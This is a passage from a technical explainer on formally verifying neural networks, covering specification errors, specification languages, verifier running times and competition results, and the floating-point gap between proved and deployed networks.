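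Suppose an engineer enters the heading bound in degrees, as 177.6, instead of in radians, as 3.10. After normalisation, X2 must be at least 28.2 and at most 0.5. No number satisfies both, so no input violates the requirement, and "unsat" is the logically correct answer for every network, including one with random weights.

An engineer can also make a mistake when encoding property 1, which requires the score for clear of conflict to stay at or below 1,500. The developers normalised the scores too, so the engineer has to convert the threshold from 1,500 to about 3.99. If the file still contains 1,500, the verifier will search for a score above about 561,000 on the original scale. It will presumably find none and report that the property holds, when it has only proved a limit 374 times too high. This problem doesn't arise in property 3, because the query only compares the five scores with one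 another and the developers shifted and scaled them all in the same way.

A few quick checks catch most of these mistakes. The engineer can delete the output assertions and run the query again. The verifier should then return "sat" and an input that looks sensible when converted back to feet and degrees. The engineer can also test a requirement known to be false, which should produce a counterexample. Finally, a colleague who has not seen the original sentence can translate the file back into words, which would probably have revealed the one-sided heading in property 3.

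### From the network to the program around it

Normalisation is a mild case of what Cordeiro and colleagues call the embedding gap, the difference between a requirement about real things and a property about the vectors of numbers that the network receives. Their example is a yes/no input, x, which developers encode as 0 or 1. A faithful query would state that x = 0 or x = 1, but each "or" gives the verifier more cases to consider, and twenty such inputs have 1,048,576 combinations. Engineers therefore usually write 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, which also allows meaningless values such as 0.97.

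A proof over the whole interval is still valid, because the interval includes 0 and 1, the only values the input can actually take. A counterexample at 0.97 may be spurious, however, because the network might behave correctly at both of those values. The engineer then has to repeat the query with exact values for at least some of the inputs.

The network is also only one part of a program. Let e be the code that turns real-world data into the network's input, u the code that turns its output into a decision, and s the rest of the program. To prove that the whole program has a property Ψ, Cordeiro and colleagues divide the work into three lemmas, using Ξ for a property of the network and Φ for a property of the network together with its conversions:

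1. Ξ(f). The network has the property. For property 3, this is the verifier's result about normalised numbers.
2. For every g: if Ξ(g), then Φ(u ∘ g ∘ e). Any network with that property, once combined with the conversion code, meets the requirement in physical terms. Here the proof has to cover the normalisation and the rule that the lowest score wins.
3. For every h: if Φ(h), then Ψ(s(h)). Any component that meets the physical requirement makes the complete program meet its own. For ACAS Xu, s includes the code that selects one of the 45 networks, so the proof must deal with the three that property 3 leaves out.

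Lemmas 2 and 3 hold for any network with the right property, so after retraining, engineers need to re-prove only Lemma 1. In practice, researchers seldom go beyond Lemma 1. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues observe in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that few verification methods cover the entire pipeline, and single out data processing as a neglected step.

### The missing formula for realistic inputs

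Suppose a verifier finds that a pedestrian detector misreads an image of coloured static. No working camera will produce that image, so the engineer would like to exclude it and all other inputs that cannot occur. Researchers call the inputs that a network will meet in use the data manifold. Nobody has a formula for it for photographs and scans. A formula that separated possible street scenes from impossible images would have to capture much of what developers hope the network will learn.

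Engineers usually use the training data as a substitute, drawing a small region of radius ε around each example and checking local robustness inside it. The result is the percentage of examples around which the network is provably robust, and the space between the regions remains unchecked. Two photographs of a busy street taken a second apart usually differ at some pixel by far more than ε, so a proof about one probably does not cover the other. The specification also has the same gaps as the data, so if no training image shows a wheelchair, the checks will not cover wheelchairs. A large data set can contain hundreds of millions of items, each with its own region to verify.

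Dolcetti and colleagues describe another approach, which is to train a generative network to turn the state of a system, such as a vehicle's position, into a plausible camera image. The verifier can then check the generator and the original network together for all states in a range. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so someone still has to show that these include the images the camera will deliver.

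Unrealistic inputs are easier to exclude when the inputs are named variables, such as age. A bank can exclude 20-year-old applicants with 30 years of employment by adding one linear inequality on age and years employed. Each exclusion assumes that such inputs won't occur, and that assumption needs its own evidence, because an engineer who keeps excluding counterexamples can eventually prove any property. A broken sensor can also still produce excluded inputs. Cordeiro and colleagues see no reason to require particular behaviour on inputs outside normal operation, but the developers of a safety system still have to handle them, for example with a runtime monitor that detects them and switches to a fallback.

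### Languages for writing properties

VNN-LIB describes properties one number at a time, so a robustness query for a single 28 by 28 pixel image needs two bounds for each of 784 pixels. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the one-line formula for robustness grows to a couple of thousand lines. They also criticised VNN-LIB 1.0 for handling only one network at a time, lacking a formal definition of its grammar and meaning, and having no way to refer to a data set.

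Two higher-level languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, let engineers write something closer to the original requirement and then compile it into queries for a verifier. In Vehicle, property 3 could look like this:

```
property3 = forall x .
  inRange x and closingHeadOn x =>
    not (advises clearOfConflict x)
```

The engineer defines `inRange` and `closingHeadOn` elsewhere in the file, in feet and radians, and writes the normalisation once as a function. The compiler calculates the intervals and negates the requirement. Vehicle also checks that lists and tables of numbers have matching sizes. It can export a verified property to Agda, a proof assistant, where engineers can use it to prove lemma 3. Of the eight tools that Cordeiro and colleagues compared, only Vehicle addressed the embedding gap. According to *Verifying a specification*, a page from an older version of Vehicle's manual, the user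 supplies the network, the data set and ε on the command line, so one specification can serve every retrained version of the network.

CAISAR is based on WhyML, an existing language for program verification. Its main advantage is that it can pass one specification to many different verifiers. It can also handle several networks and load data sets. However, its types cannot record the size of an input, so it may miss errors that Vehicle would catch. According to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), CAISAR reads support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, as well as neural networks, and supports a subset of the 193 operations that ONNX defined at the time.

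| Language | What it can express | Length | Defined meaning | Tool support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNN-LIB 1.0 | One network with one input list and one output list | Grows with the number of inputs | None | Most verifiers |
| VNN-LIB 2.0 | Several networks, inputs and outputs; hidden layers | Grows with the number of inputs | Yes, given a meaning for ONNX | Several leading teams committed by May 2026 |
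| CAISAR | Several networks; data sets | Short | Yes | Verifiers that read VNN-LIB |
| Vehicle | General "for every" statements; data sets; conversion code | Short | Yes | Far fewer verifiers; link to Agda |

A short specification is easier to review, although the compiler becomes one more program that could contain an error.

*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new version in December 2025. A query can now declare several networks and state that two of them are the same, so a verifier can reuse its bounds for both copies when it checks global robustness or monotonicity. Users of version 1.0 had to merge the copies into a single file first. Roy and colleagues formally defined the grammar and meaning of queries and checked the definitions for consistency in Agda. A query must also declare which kind of number the network uses. The type `real` explicitly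 allows the verifier to treat the network as if it computed with exact real numbers, even though the deployed program will round its results.

With VNN-LIB 2.0, people writing queries still have to list the bounds for each number separately, negate the requirement by hand and produce a separate query for each item in a data set. A verifier may also support only part of the new version and reject, for example, any query that involves two networks. The standard now includes a command that other programs can use to check this in advance.

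### What the operations in an ONNX file mean

The meaning of a VNN-LIB query also depends on the operations in the accompanying ONNX file, and ONNX describes some of them loosely. Cordeiro and colleagues found that its documentation explained convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in a single sentence without a mathematical definition, and referred readers to other software for the details of some other operations. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) is less critical, judging that ONNX more or less provides a mathematical meaning. The definitions also change. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) counted 18 successive sets of operations, with 149 additions and 217 updates. VNN-LIB 2.0 allows for these changes by letting the operations be defined separately for each version of ONNX, but someone still has to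 write those definitions.

A working group called SONNX (Safe ONNX) has been trying to do so since 2024. *Dependable AI*, an announcement by Critical Software, which is a member, lists Airbus, Thales and the French research centre ONERA among the other members. The group is preparing a safety-related profile, a restricted version of ONNX with precise definitions. Roy and colleagues reported in May 2026 that the profile had no release date. Jenn's *SONNX*, a talk at a 2026 conference on electronic design, offered "initial results".

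*Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a code repository derived from the project, defines operations such as addition and the sigmoid function, each in a mathematical and an executable version. Its developers proved that the executable versions follow the mathematical ones, and generated C code from the executable versions. The repository covers a small part of ONNX. The developers of a network that estimates a helicopter's weight considered the profile but continued to use standard ONNX. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) calls the profile promising, but notes that its practical value depends on qualified tools, meaning tools that their developers have shown can be trusted in an approval. An engineer who verifies a network today should therefore record the ONNX version and test that the verifier and the deployed software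 agree on every operation in the file.

### Proofs and the physical world

Critics of formal verification object that a proof is about symbols, while crashes and overdoses happen in the physical world. This is a strong objection to the most ambitious claims, such as a guarantee that a car will never crash, because nobody can write equations for a city street with all its drivers, weather and worn road markings. Even successful uses of formal methods have a limited scope. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to check the design of a navigation computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. The check covered the design's response to every permitted input, but not physical failures such as a defective transistor or a torn parachute.

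Supporters can reply that a proof can still settle a bounded claim under stated assumptions. For property 3, the claim is that the network never recommends "clear of conflict" for any reading within the bounds. This claim applies to the aircraft if the sensors are accurate, the program selects one of the 42 verified networks and converts the readings correctly, and the deployed code computes the same results as the network the verifier examined. Engineers can test each assumption separately, but the claim itself needs a proof.

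Engineers can also account for some measurement error in the property. If bench tests support a maximum error of 50 feet for the distance sensor, engineers can widen the range in the query from 1,500–1,800 feet to 1,450–1,850. A proof would then cover every reading the sensor could give when the true distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet. The same method works for a blood glucose reading with a known margin of error, but not for a camera, because nobody can put a comparable bound on the difference between a street and its image.

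## Getting an answer: network size, running time and timeouts

Once the query files are ready, a verifier may take a second or a day to return an answer, or it may never return one. The network's size is a poor predictor of the running time, which also depends on how the network behaves over the query's input set.

### What drives the running time

Running time depends mainly on the number of undecided ReLUs, those for which the verifier's bounds allow both the active and the inactive case. For example, suppose a unit computes z = x₁ + x₂ − 1, with inputs within ε of x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.8, so that z lies between 0.8 − 2ε and 0.8 + 2ε. If ε is 0.1, z is always positive and the verifier can treat the unit as a linear formula. If ε is 0.5, z can have either sign and the verifier may have to consider both cases. With k undecided units there are up to 2ᵏ cases, however many units the network has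 in total. A network of 100,000 units with 20 undecided therefore has at most about a million cases, while a network of 300 units with 100 undecided could have about 10³⁰.

A program called ReluSplitter isolates this effect by rewriting a network so that more units are undecided, without changing its output for any input. In the 2026 contest, Ladner and colleagues gave the tools three times the usual time limit for the rewritten networks. The benchmark included both the original and rewritten networks. Two tools settled all 120 of its queries, and PyRAT, the verifier that came third overall, settled 94.

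The perturbation radius and the number of inputs both affect how many units are undecided. In the first layer, a unit's sum can move in either direction by up to

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|),

where the w's are its weights. If the weights have an average size of 0.1, the sum can move by ε with ten inputs and by 100ε with a thousand. Later layers start from these wider ranges, so more of their units are undecided too.

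The number of inputs also limits how a verifier can split the problem. Halving the range of each of five inputs produces 32 smaller sets. Doing the same for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 inputs, would produce 2³⁰⁷² sets. PyRAT therefore splits the inputs on small problems and the ReLUs on larger networks.

Some layers are hard to verify even when few units are undecided. A sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, has no straight pieces, so the verifier has to enclose the curve between straight lines. This leaves some slack unless the input range is very narrow. Attention, the central operation in transformers, multiplies computed values by one another, so both factors vary at once.

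The contest includes two vision transformers with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters (weights and biases), which their developers had cut to two or three layers to make them easier to verify. The queries allow each pixel to change by one grey level. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 123 of the 200 queries. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but no other tool proved more than 123, and ACT had ten wrong answers or missing counterexamples on other benchmarks. The developers had also removed the images for which they could find a counterexample, so this benchmark is unlikely to expose a false proof.

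### Two Boeing networks in 2021

In 2021 Kouvaros and colleagues checked the local robustness of two networks developed by Boeing, using Venus, a complete verifier for ReLU networks. Venus turns a query into linear constraints, with a 0-or-1 variable for each undecided ReLU, and passes them to the Gurobi optimiser.

The first network classifies obstacles in images taken from an approaching aircraft. Boeing trained it to recognise vehicles and people, and the network outputs "novel object" if neither score reaches a threshold. Each image has 255 × 255 pixels in three colours, so the network has 195,075 inputs, and it has roughly 100,000 neurons. Its false alarm rate was 20% and its overall error rate was 30%. At first Venus ran out of memory or time while writing down the constraints. The team fixed this by using the fact that each unit in a convolutional network depends on only a small part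 of the previous layer.

They then chose 20 correctly classified images at random and tried three radii, with a limit of 7,200 seconds per query on a ten-core processor. The last column of the table gives the total time the queries would take if run one after another.

| Radius ε | Proved (average time) | Counterexample (average time) | Timeout | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 (2,500 s) | 0 | 0 | 13.9 hours |
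| 0.001 | 6 (2,720 s) | 2 (4,850 s) | 12 | 31.2 hours |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 (4,200 s) | 10 | 31.7 hours |

The total for the middle row is 6 × 2,720 + 2 × 4,850 + 12 × 7,200 = 112,420 seconds, or about 31 hours. Queries that timed out took just over three quarters of that time. At the same rate, 1,000 images would take 65 days. Because the timed-out queries gave no answer, the true share of robust images could be anything from 30% (6 of 20) to 90% (18 of 20).

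The proofs cover very little. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.001 is a quarter of a grey level, which is too small a change for an ordinary camera image to record. If the network reads the camera's values directly, the original is the only recordable image within that radius, and a single test would have covered it. A radius of 0.01 allows changes of about two and a half levels, so it includes other recordable images, but Venus proved nothing at that radius.

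The second network helps an aircraft land at an airport without a control tower. Its eight inputs are the position (two coordinates), heading and speed of the aircraft and of another vehicle, the intruder. It has two hidden layers of 128 ReLUs and a sigmoid that outputs the probability of a collision. If this probability exceeds 0.75, the aircraft abandons the landing and tries again. Venus could not handle the sigmoid, so the team checked the sigmoid's input instead. Because a sigmoid's output always rises with its input, the output exceeds 0.75 exactly when the input exceeds ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10.

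Kouvaros and colleagues took 50 simulated situations that ended safely and 50 that ended in a collision, and checked each at six perturbation radii from 0.05 to 1.5. Venus proved the network robust in every safe situation. In the collision situations, it found two violations at the smallest radius and five at the largest. They suggested that a large perturbation may turn a collision course into a safe one, in which case the network's changed answer would be correct. By the reported averages, all 600 queries took about one minute of computing, compared with 77 hours for the 60 image queries.

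Sensors often fail one at a time, so the team also varied each input on its own, at a radius of 1. In 50 collision situations, they found one violation for each of seven inputs and three for the intruder's speed, which is weak evidence that speed matters most. The approach is still useful because it can show which sensor needs the tightest accuracy requirement, and each query took less than 0.3 seconds. However, a radius of 1 means something different for a heading than for a position, so it would be better to take each input's range from the sensor's specifications.

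### What verifiers could settle in 2025 and 2026

Verifiers have improved greatly since then, mainly because the best ones now run bound propagation on graphics processors. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), compared seven tools on 16 main benchmarks and nine optional ones. The organisers ran every tool on rented cloud machines of equal cost. In 2026, ten of the thirteen tools used a machine with 32 virtual processors, 128 GB of memory and a graphics processor with another 24 GB. Time limits in the 2026 main track averaged 141 seconds per query, about a fiftieth of Boeing's.

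α,β-CROWN had also won in 2025. It settled 2,575 of 2,699 queries in the main track in 2025 (95%) and 3,164 of 3,373 in 2026 (94%). The slight fall does not mean that the tool got worse, because the 2026 main track took in several benchmarks that had previously been optional, including the vision transformers. Vibecheck, which came second with 3,108, was new. Researchers at Stony Brook University had built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. The minimal tool SuperSimple settled 1,551 queries (46%) without a graphics processor, which is closer to what a newcomer could expect without specialist help.

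The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on benchmarks that resemble systems in the three sectors, followed by some that are useful for comparing sizes.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Settled 2025 | Settled 2026 | Proofs and counterexamples, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 of 62 | 62 of 62 | 45 and 17 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 | 59 and 1 |
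| Distance to a vehicle in a generated image | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 of 21 | 20 of 21 | 8 and 12 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 43 of 45 | 36 of 45 | 0 and 36 |
| Filter for medical and other chatbot questions | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 | 1,080 of 1,080 | 418 and 662 |
| Image classifier, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 | 160 of 200 | 127 and 33 |
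| Vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 | 123 of 200 | 123 and 0 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 18 and 0 |
| Artificial "lattice" networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 | 20 and 12 |

Small differences between the years may be due to chance, because the organisers draw new queries for many of the benchmarks. A query also counts as settled when a tool finds a counterexample, which shows that the network lacks the property, and such queries can be the majority. In 2026 no tool proved any property of the traffic sign networks, and 61% of the queries about the chatbot filter ended in a counterexample.

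The contest covers medicine only through the chatbot filter, which screens questions put to medical assistants. It has no benchmarks for drug dosing, medical scans or finance. A credit-scoring network with a few dozen inputs and thousands of parameters would be about the size of the chatbot filter, so running time should seldom be an obstacle to verifying it. The benchmark closest to a credit model's monotonicity requirement uses networks for databases and video streaming. Some of its 194 queries require a larger output for a larger input, and α,β-CROWN settled all 194 in both years.

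The percentages for a new project could be lower or higher. Tool developers can tune their settings to the benchmarks, so an engineer with an unfamiliar network may do worse. But several image benchmarks exclude queries that simple methods could settle, so an ordinary set of images would contain more easy queries.

A high score can also include wrong answers. In 2025 the verifier NNV reported 190 of the 200 queries about the 100-class image classifiers as proved, far more than any other verifier. α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples to 29, so at least 19 queries received both answers. When Kaulen and colleagues rescored the results, accepting counterexamples that missed the condition by up to a millionth, they marked 19 of NNV's answers as wrong, and NNV fell from first place on the benchmark to a score of zero. NNV's developers say that one of its methods for large networks gives only probabilistic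 guarantees, so an engineer should find out which method produced a "proved" result before relying on it.

### Thousands, millions or 68 million

Published limits on the size of network that a verifier can handle differ by a factor of more than ten thousand. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), which argues for certifying AI systems statistically, says that formal verification becomes intractable above "a few thousand neurons". It cites the proof by Katz and colleagues that the problem is NP-complete, but that proof concerns how running time grows in the worst case and does not give a maximum size. Boeing's image classifier is an exception to the claimed limit, since it has about 100,000 neurons and Venus settled all 20 queries at the smallest radius.

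Levy and Perl also report that an exact method for calculating what fraction of the input set violates a property timed out after 24 hours on networks only slightly larger than ACAS Xu. Verification is easier, because a verifier can stop at the first violation.

Other papers from 2025 and 2026 put the limit at a few million, or at 68 million nodes. The first figure matches the image classifiers in the contest, which have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. The best tool leaves between a tenth and a fifth of the queries on them unsettled. The second figure probably comes from the benchmark on distance to a vehicle, whose largest network has 68 million parameters, not nodes. That network also has only five inputs, and the queries restrict each one to a small range.

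Boeing's networks show how misleading parameter and neuron counts can be. Convolution applies the same few weights at every position in an image, so the published layer sizes imply only about 10,300 parameters for the image classifier, compared with about 17,800 for the landing network. Yet the image classifier, which took hours to verify, has about 400 times as many neurons. Neither count accounts for the set of inputs a query covers. Some of the queries about VGG-16, the largest network in the contest, allow only a single pixel to change, which helps explain how a verifier can settle them all.

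An engineer can learn more from a short trial than from any published limit. The engineer can run bound propagation once over the intended input set, count the undecided units, and give a few typical queries to a complete verifier. If most of these queries time out, the project needs to change before anyone writes hundreds more.

### After a timeout

The easiest response to an unsettled query is to try another verifier or allow more time. On the database and video-streaming benchmark in 2025, α,β-CROWN settled all 194 queries and PyRAT only 40. A year later PyRAT settled 163, this time on a machine with a graphics processor. Unsettled queries are therefore worth keeping and running again on newer tools. Allowing more time is less reliable, because nobody can say whether Boeing's unsettled images would take a few more hours or too long to be practical.

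If the input set is split into smaller pieces and the verifier proves the property on every piece, the property holds on the whole set. With five inputs, halving each range gives 32 queries that can run in parallel. If 30 end in a proof and two time out, the engineer knows which two regions remain unproved. The system could then use a runtime monitor to switch to a fallback whenever the inputs enter either region. The fallback must itself be safe, and the network is unavailable in those regions.

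Shrinking the set of inputs reduces what the proof covers, and the set can easily become too small for the proof to have practical value. One contest benchmark tests whether a classifier still recognises indoor objects when the camera moves, and α,β-CROWN settled 99 of its 100 queries in 2026. But the movements are about a hundredth of a millimetre, far less than the vibration of any robot that might carry the camera.

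Another option is to train the network so that it is easier to verify. During training, the developers compute bounds on the outputs for a small region around each example, and penalise the network if those bounds allow a wrong class. A common formula is

loss = (1 − w) × L₁ + w × L₂,

where L₁ measures errors on deliberately disturbed examples, L₂ measures the worst error that the bounds allow, and w sets the balance. The second term pushes the network towards weights that give tight bounds. Raising w usually makes verification easier and the network less accurate.

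Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust.

| Network and radius | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
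| Wider layers, 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| Standard width, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| Wider layers, 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

Networks with ordinary training typically get well over 90% of these photographs right. Accuracy therefore falls by around ten percentage points even at a radius of two grey levels, and at eight levels the network is wrong on more than four images in ten. Few manufacturers of medical or vehicle systems could accept such losses. The loss may be smaller for a network with a few meaningful inputs, but the developers would have to measure it and repeat all their other tests on the retrained network.

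In the same figures, at the smaller radius, the smaller standard network is 1.83 points less accurate than the wider one but has 5.76 points more certified accuracy and fewer than half as many timeouts. It is not necessarily more robust. If every image that timed out were robust, the wider network would be robust on 74.6% of images and the standard network on 72.6%. A developer who chooses the smaller network may therefore be giving up some real robustness to get more that a verifier can prove. Removing inputs that add little to accuracy, or replacing sigmoids with ReLUs, may sacrifice less than cutting layers.

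The engineer can also weaken the property. If the verifier times out on "a higher income never lowers the score", it might still prove that a higher income never lowers the score by more than one point. Boeing's classifier mistook one vehicle for a novel object at a radius of 0.01. If the aircraft avoids novel objects as carefully as vehicles, the property could allow either answer. The contest's object-detection benchmark similarly requires only that at least one of the boxes the network draws still identifies the object, and α,β-CROWN settled 66 of 72 such queries in 2026. Whoever weakens a property has to show that the weaker version is still enough for safety. The verifier can't determine this, so specialists in the application have to judge it.

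Whichever response the engineer chooses, the record should list the remaining timeouts separately. Reporting "no counterexample for 18 of 20 images" for Boeing's middle row would be accurate, but readers could miss that Venus proved the property for only six.

### Why closed loops are harder

Each of these queries concerns a single decision. In a closed loop, the network's output changes its next inputs, so a verifier has to carry a set of possible states from one step to the next. Any looseness in its bounds carries over as well.

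Suppose x is a car's distance from the centre of its lane in metres, initially between −1 and 1. A network outputs the correction u = −0.5x, and the next position is x + u. The car halves its distance at every step and is within a millimetre of the centre after ten. But a verifier that bounds x and u separately finds that x is at most 1 and u at most 0.5, so the next position could be as far out as 1.5 metres. The bounds grow by half at every step and reach 58 metres after ten, so the verifier cannot rule out the car leaving the road.

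Linear bound propagation solves this example because it simplifies x + u to 0.5x. But with a real network, each undecided ReLU usually makes the bounds somewhat too wide. If the true range stays constant and the bounds grow by 5% per step, after 50 steps they are about 11 times as wide as the true range. Wider bounds also leave more ReLUs undecided at the next step, which loosens the bounds further. The verifier could instead treat the 50 steps as one long network and split it into cases, but for a controller with 300 ReLUs, the long network would have 15,000 ReLUs. The vehicle's motion also adds curved functions, such as the sine of the steering angle.

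With a certificate, a verifier does not have to follow the system through time. One kind of certificate is a set of safe states that the system never leaves once it is inside. In the example, the interval from −1 to 1 is such a set, because if x is in it, so is the next state, 0.5x. The verifier checks only one step from every state in the set, and the result then holds for any number of steps. A related certificate, the Lyapunov function, assigns each state a number that falls at every step, much as a pendulum loses energy until it comes to rest.

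Verifiers can already check certificates for small systems. The contest has 12 queries about safe sets for control tasks with two to six state variables, and three tools settled all of them in 2026. Another benchmark has 80 queries about a Lyapunov function for a simplified drone that moves in two dimensions, with a network of only 275 parameters. Two tools settled all 80, but no other tool settled more than nine. Someone also has to find the certificate before a verifier can check it, usually by training another network. The drone benchmark also uses a small neural network to approximate the drone's motion, so a proof applies to a real drone only if engineers can bound the difference between the network's predictions and the drone's actual motion.

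## Whether the proof holds for the program that runs

A proof normally concerns an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers. The deployed program instead rounds almost every result. It also goes through several conversions before it reaches the device, and each can change its outputs. Engineers call the difference between the idealised network and the running program the implementation gap.

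### From training code to chip

Developers usually train a network in PyTorch or TensorFlow, which use 32-bit floating-point numbers (float32) by default, with about seven significant digits. Some layers behave differently in training and in use. Dropout, for example, switches off random units during training so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. If dropout is still on when an engineer tests the finished network, the same input gives a different output each time, so the mistake is easy to notice.

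The next step is conversion to ONNX. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the verifier examines this translation, not the network the developers trained. A converter may mishandle a detail such as how a layer treats the edge of an image. Engineers can catch most of these errors by running both versions on a few thousand inputs and comparing the scores. Comparing only the final classes could miss an error that shifts every score without changing the class of any test input. Even programs that read the same ONNX file can disagree. In the 2025 contest, some verifiers reported counterexamples whose outputs were missing or differed from those of ONNX Runtime, a widely used program for running ONNX files. Kaulen and colleagues therefore discarded the reported outputs and recomputed them.

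A compiler then turns the file into code for a particular kind of processor. To make the code run faster, it may merge layers or choose a convolution algorithm that performs different multiplications and additions. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, add that standard mathematical functions, such as the exponential, behave differently from one C library to another. *Even the smallest number can make a big difference*, an article from the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, describes similar small differences between the Intel, Nvidia and Apple libraries that do the most demanding arithmetic. An engineer can compare the numbers the optimised program produces with those from an unoptimised build. Small differences are normal, so it helps to set a tolerance beforehand and investigate any difference above it.

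Quantisation changes the network to make it smaller and faster. A common scheme stores each weight as a whole number from −128 to 127, which is multiplied by a shared scale to approximate the original weight. With a scale of 0.01, a weight of 0.137 is stored as 14, which represents 0.14. Rounding can change each weight by up to 0.005, so the sum in a unit with 100 inputs between 0 and 1 can be off by up to 0.5. Developers normally measure accuracy again after quantising, but two networks can have the same accuracy and still disagree on many inputs. A proof about the original network therefore doesn't apply to the quantised one unless someone bounds the difference between their outputs.

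The chip may use a shorter number format than the developers did, or divide the work among its processors differently. The engineer should run the final program on the actual device many times with the same input and compare the outputs bit by bit. If the results vary, the order of operations is not fixed, but matching results don't rule this out because the order may still vary under a different workload.

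### An addition with two answers

The order matters because rounding breaks a rule of ordinary arithmetic. Let a = 100,000,000, b = −100,000,000 and c = 1. In float32,

(a + b) + c = 0 + 1 = 1,

a + (b + c) = 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 = 0.

In the second line, b + c should be −99,999,999, but float32 numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so the computer rounds the result to −100,000,000 and the 1 disappears. Because of such rounding, floating-point addition is not associative.

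A unit with 1,000 inputs has to add 1,000 products. A graphics processor divides them among many small processors and then combines the partial sums. How it divides them depends on the chip and the software library, and some programs add the partial sums in whatever order they arrive. Designers often don't fix the order because a fixed order would make fast processors wait for slow ones. Even ten numbers can be added two at a time in more than 34 million ways.

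In most networks the values differ far less in size than a and c do, so changing the order affects only the last digits. That can still change a decision when two scores are almost equal.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, ICML 2025) distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output the network would give in exact real arithmetic, even though the verifier computes in floating point. It is practically sound if its bounds contain whatever the deployed program outputs, including when the order of operations varies from run to run.

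With the three numbers above, a theoretically sound verifier can prove a property that the deployed program violates. Suppose the verifier uses interval arithmetic and rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which makes it theoretically sound. If it computes (a + b) + c, it obtains the interval [1, 1], which contains the exact answer, so it can prove that the sum is positive. But a deployed program that computes a + (b + c) outputs 0.

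Szász and colleagues proved that interval analysis and its variants, which verifiers currently use to achieve theoretical soundness, do not guarantee practical soundness. They also tested eight verifiers on networks whose behaviour depends on features of the deployment environment, such as the order and precision of its arithmetic, and found that none was practically sound.

Many leading tools do not aim even for theoretical soundness. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV among the verifiers that assume exact arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations.

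Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness would take far more computation, because the verifier has to cover every possible order of operations as well as every input. They suspect that this extra problem is NP-hard but have not proved it. The cost depends on how tight the bounds need to be, though. A standard formula limits the error in a float32 sum of n numbers, whatever the order, to about

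(n − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|).

For 1,000 products with an average size of 0.1, the bound on the rounding error is about 0.006. The formula takes almost no time to evaluate, but it assumes the largest possible rounding error at every addition, and the resulting bounds widen from layer to layer.

### Do ordinary networks have this problem?

The networks that Szász and colleagues used were purpose-built, so they show that false proofs are possible without showing how common they are. Murray's experiments are more informative about ordinary networks. They used a certifier, a program that checks robustness with a single inequality:

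m > L × ε,

where m is the gap between the highest score and another class's score, ε is the perturbation radius and L limits how quickly the gap can change as the input changes. The certifier computes in exact arithmetic, and its developers have formally verified it, but it assumes that the network computes exactly too.

For three ordinarily trained image classifiers, Murray searched within the usual radius of every certified test image for an image that the float32 program would classify differently, and found none. Murray then altered the networks to make their rounding errors far larger, by a factor of about a million in the handwritten-digit network. This time the search found counterexamples to 24 of 9,549 certificates for that network, and to 204 and 370 certificates for the other two. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, so an accuracy test would not have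 revealed the alteration.

The unaltered networks also had false certificates, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far below the usual 0.141 to 0.3. With 16-bit arithmetic, the radii at which false certificates occurred rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009.

These results are reassuring, but the search could have missed violations. The certifier is also conservative, so most images pass with a margin that absorbs small rounding errors. A complete verifier can prove a property that only just holds, which leaves no such margin. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) describes how rounding can invalidate the guarantees of such tools. For a float32 network that a company trained itself, rounding is unlikely to invalidate a proof with a comfortable margin. A hospital or bank that buys a network from a supplier has less reason for confidence,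 because it does not control the weights.

### Verifying the code itself

The most direct remedy is to verify the program that will run, including its rounding. This can reveal failures that a proof in exact arithmetic does not cover. For example, the output of SoftSign, an activation function that computes x / (|x| + 1), always rises with its input in exact arithmetic. But Manino and colleagues give a float32 example in which it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at about x = 15.000003, because the program rounds the denominator up.

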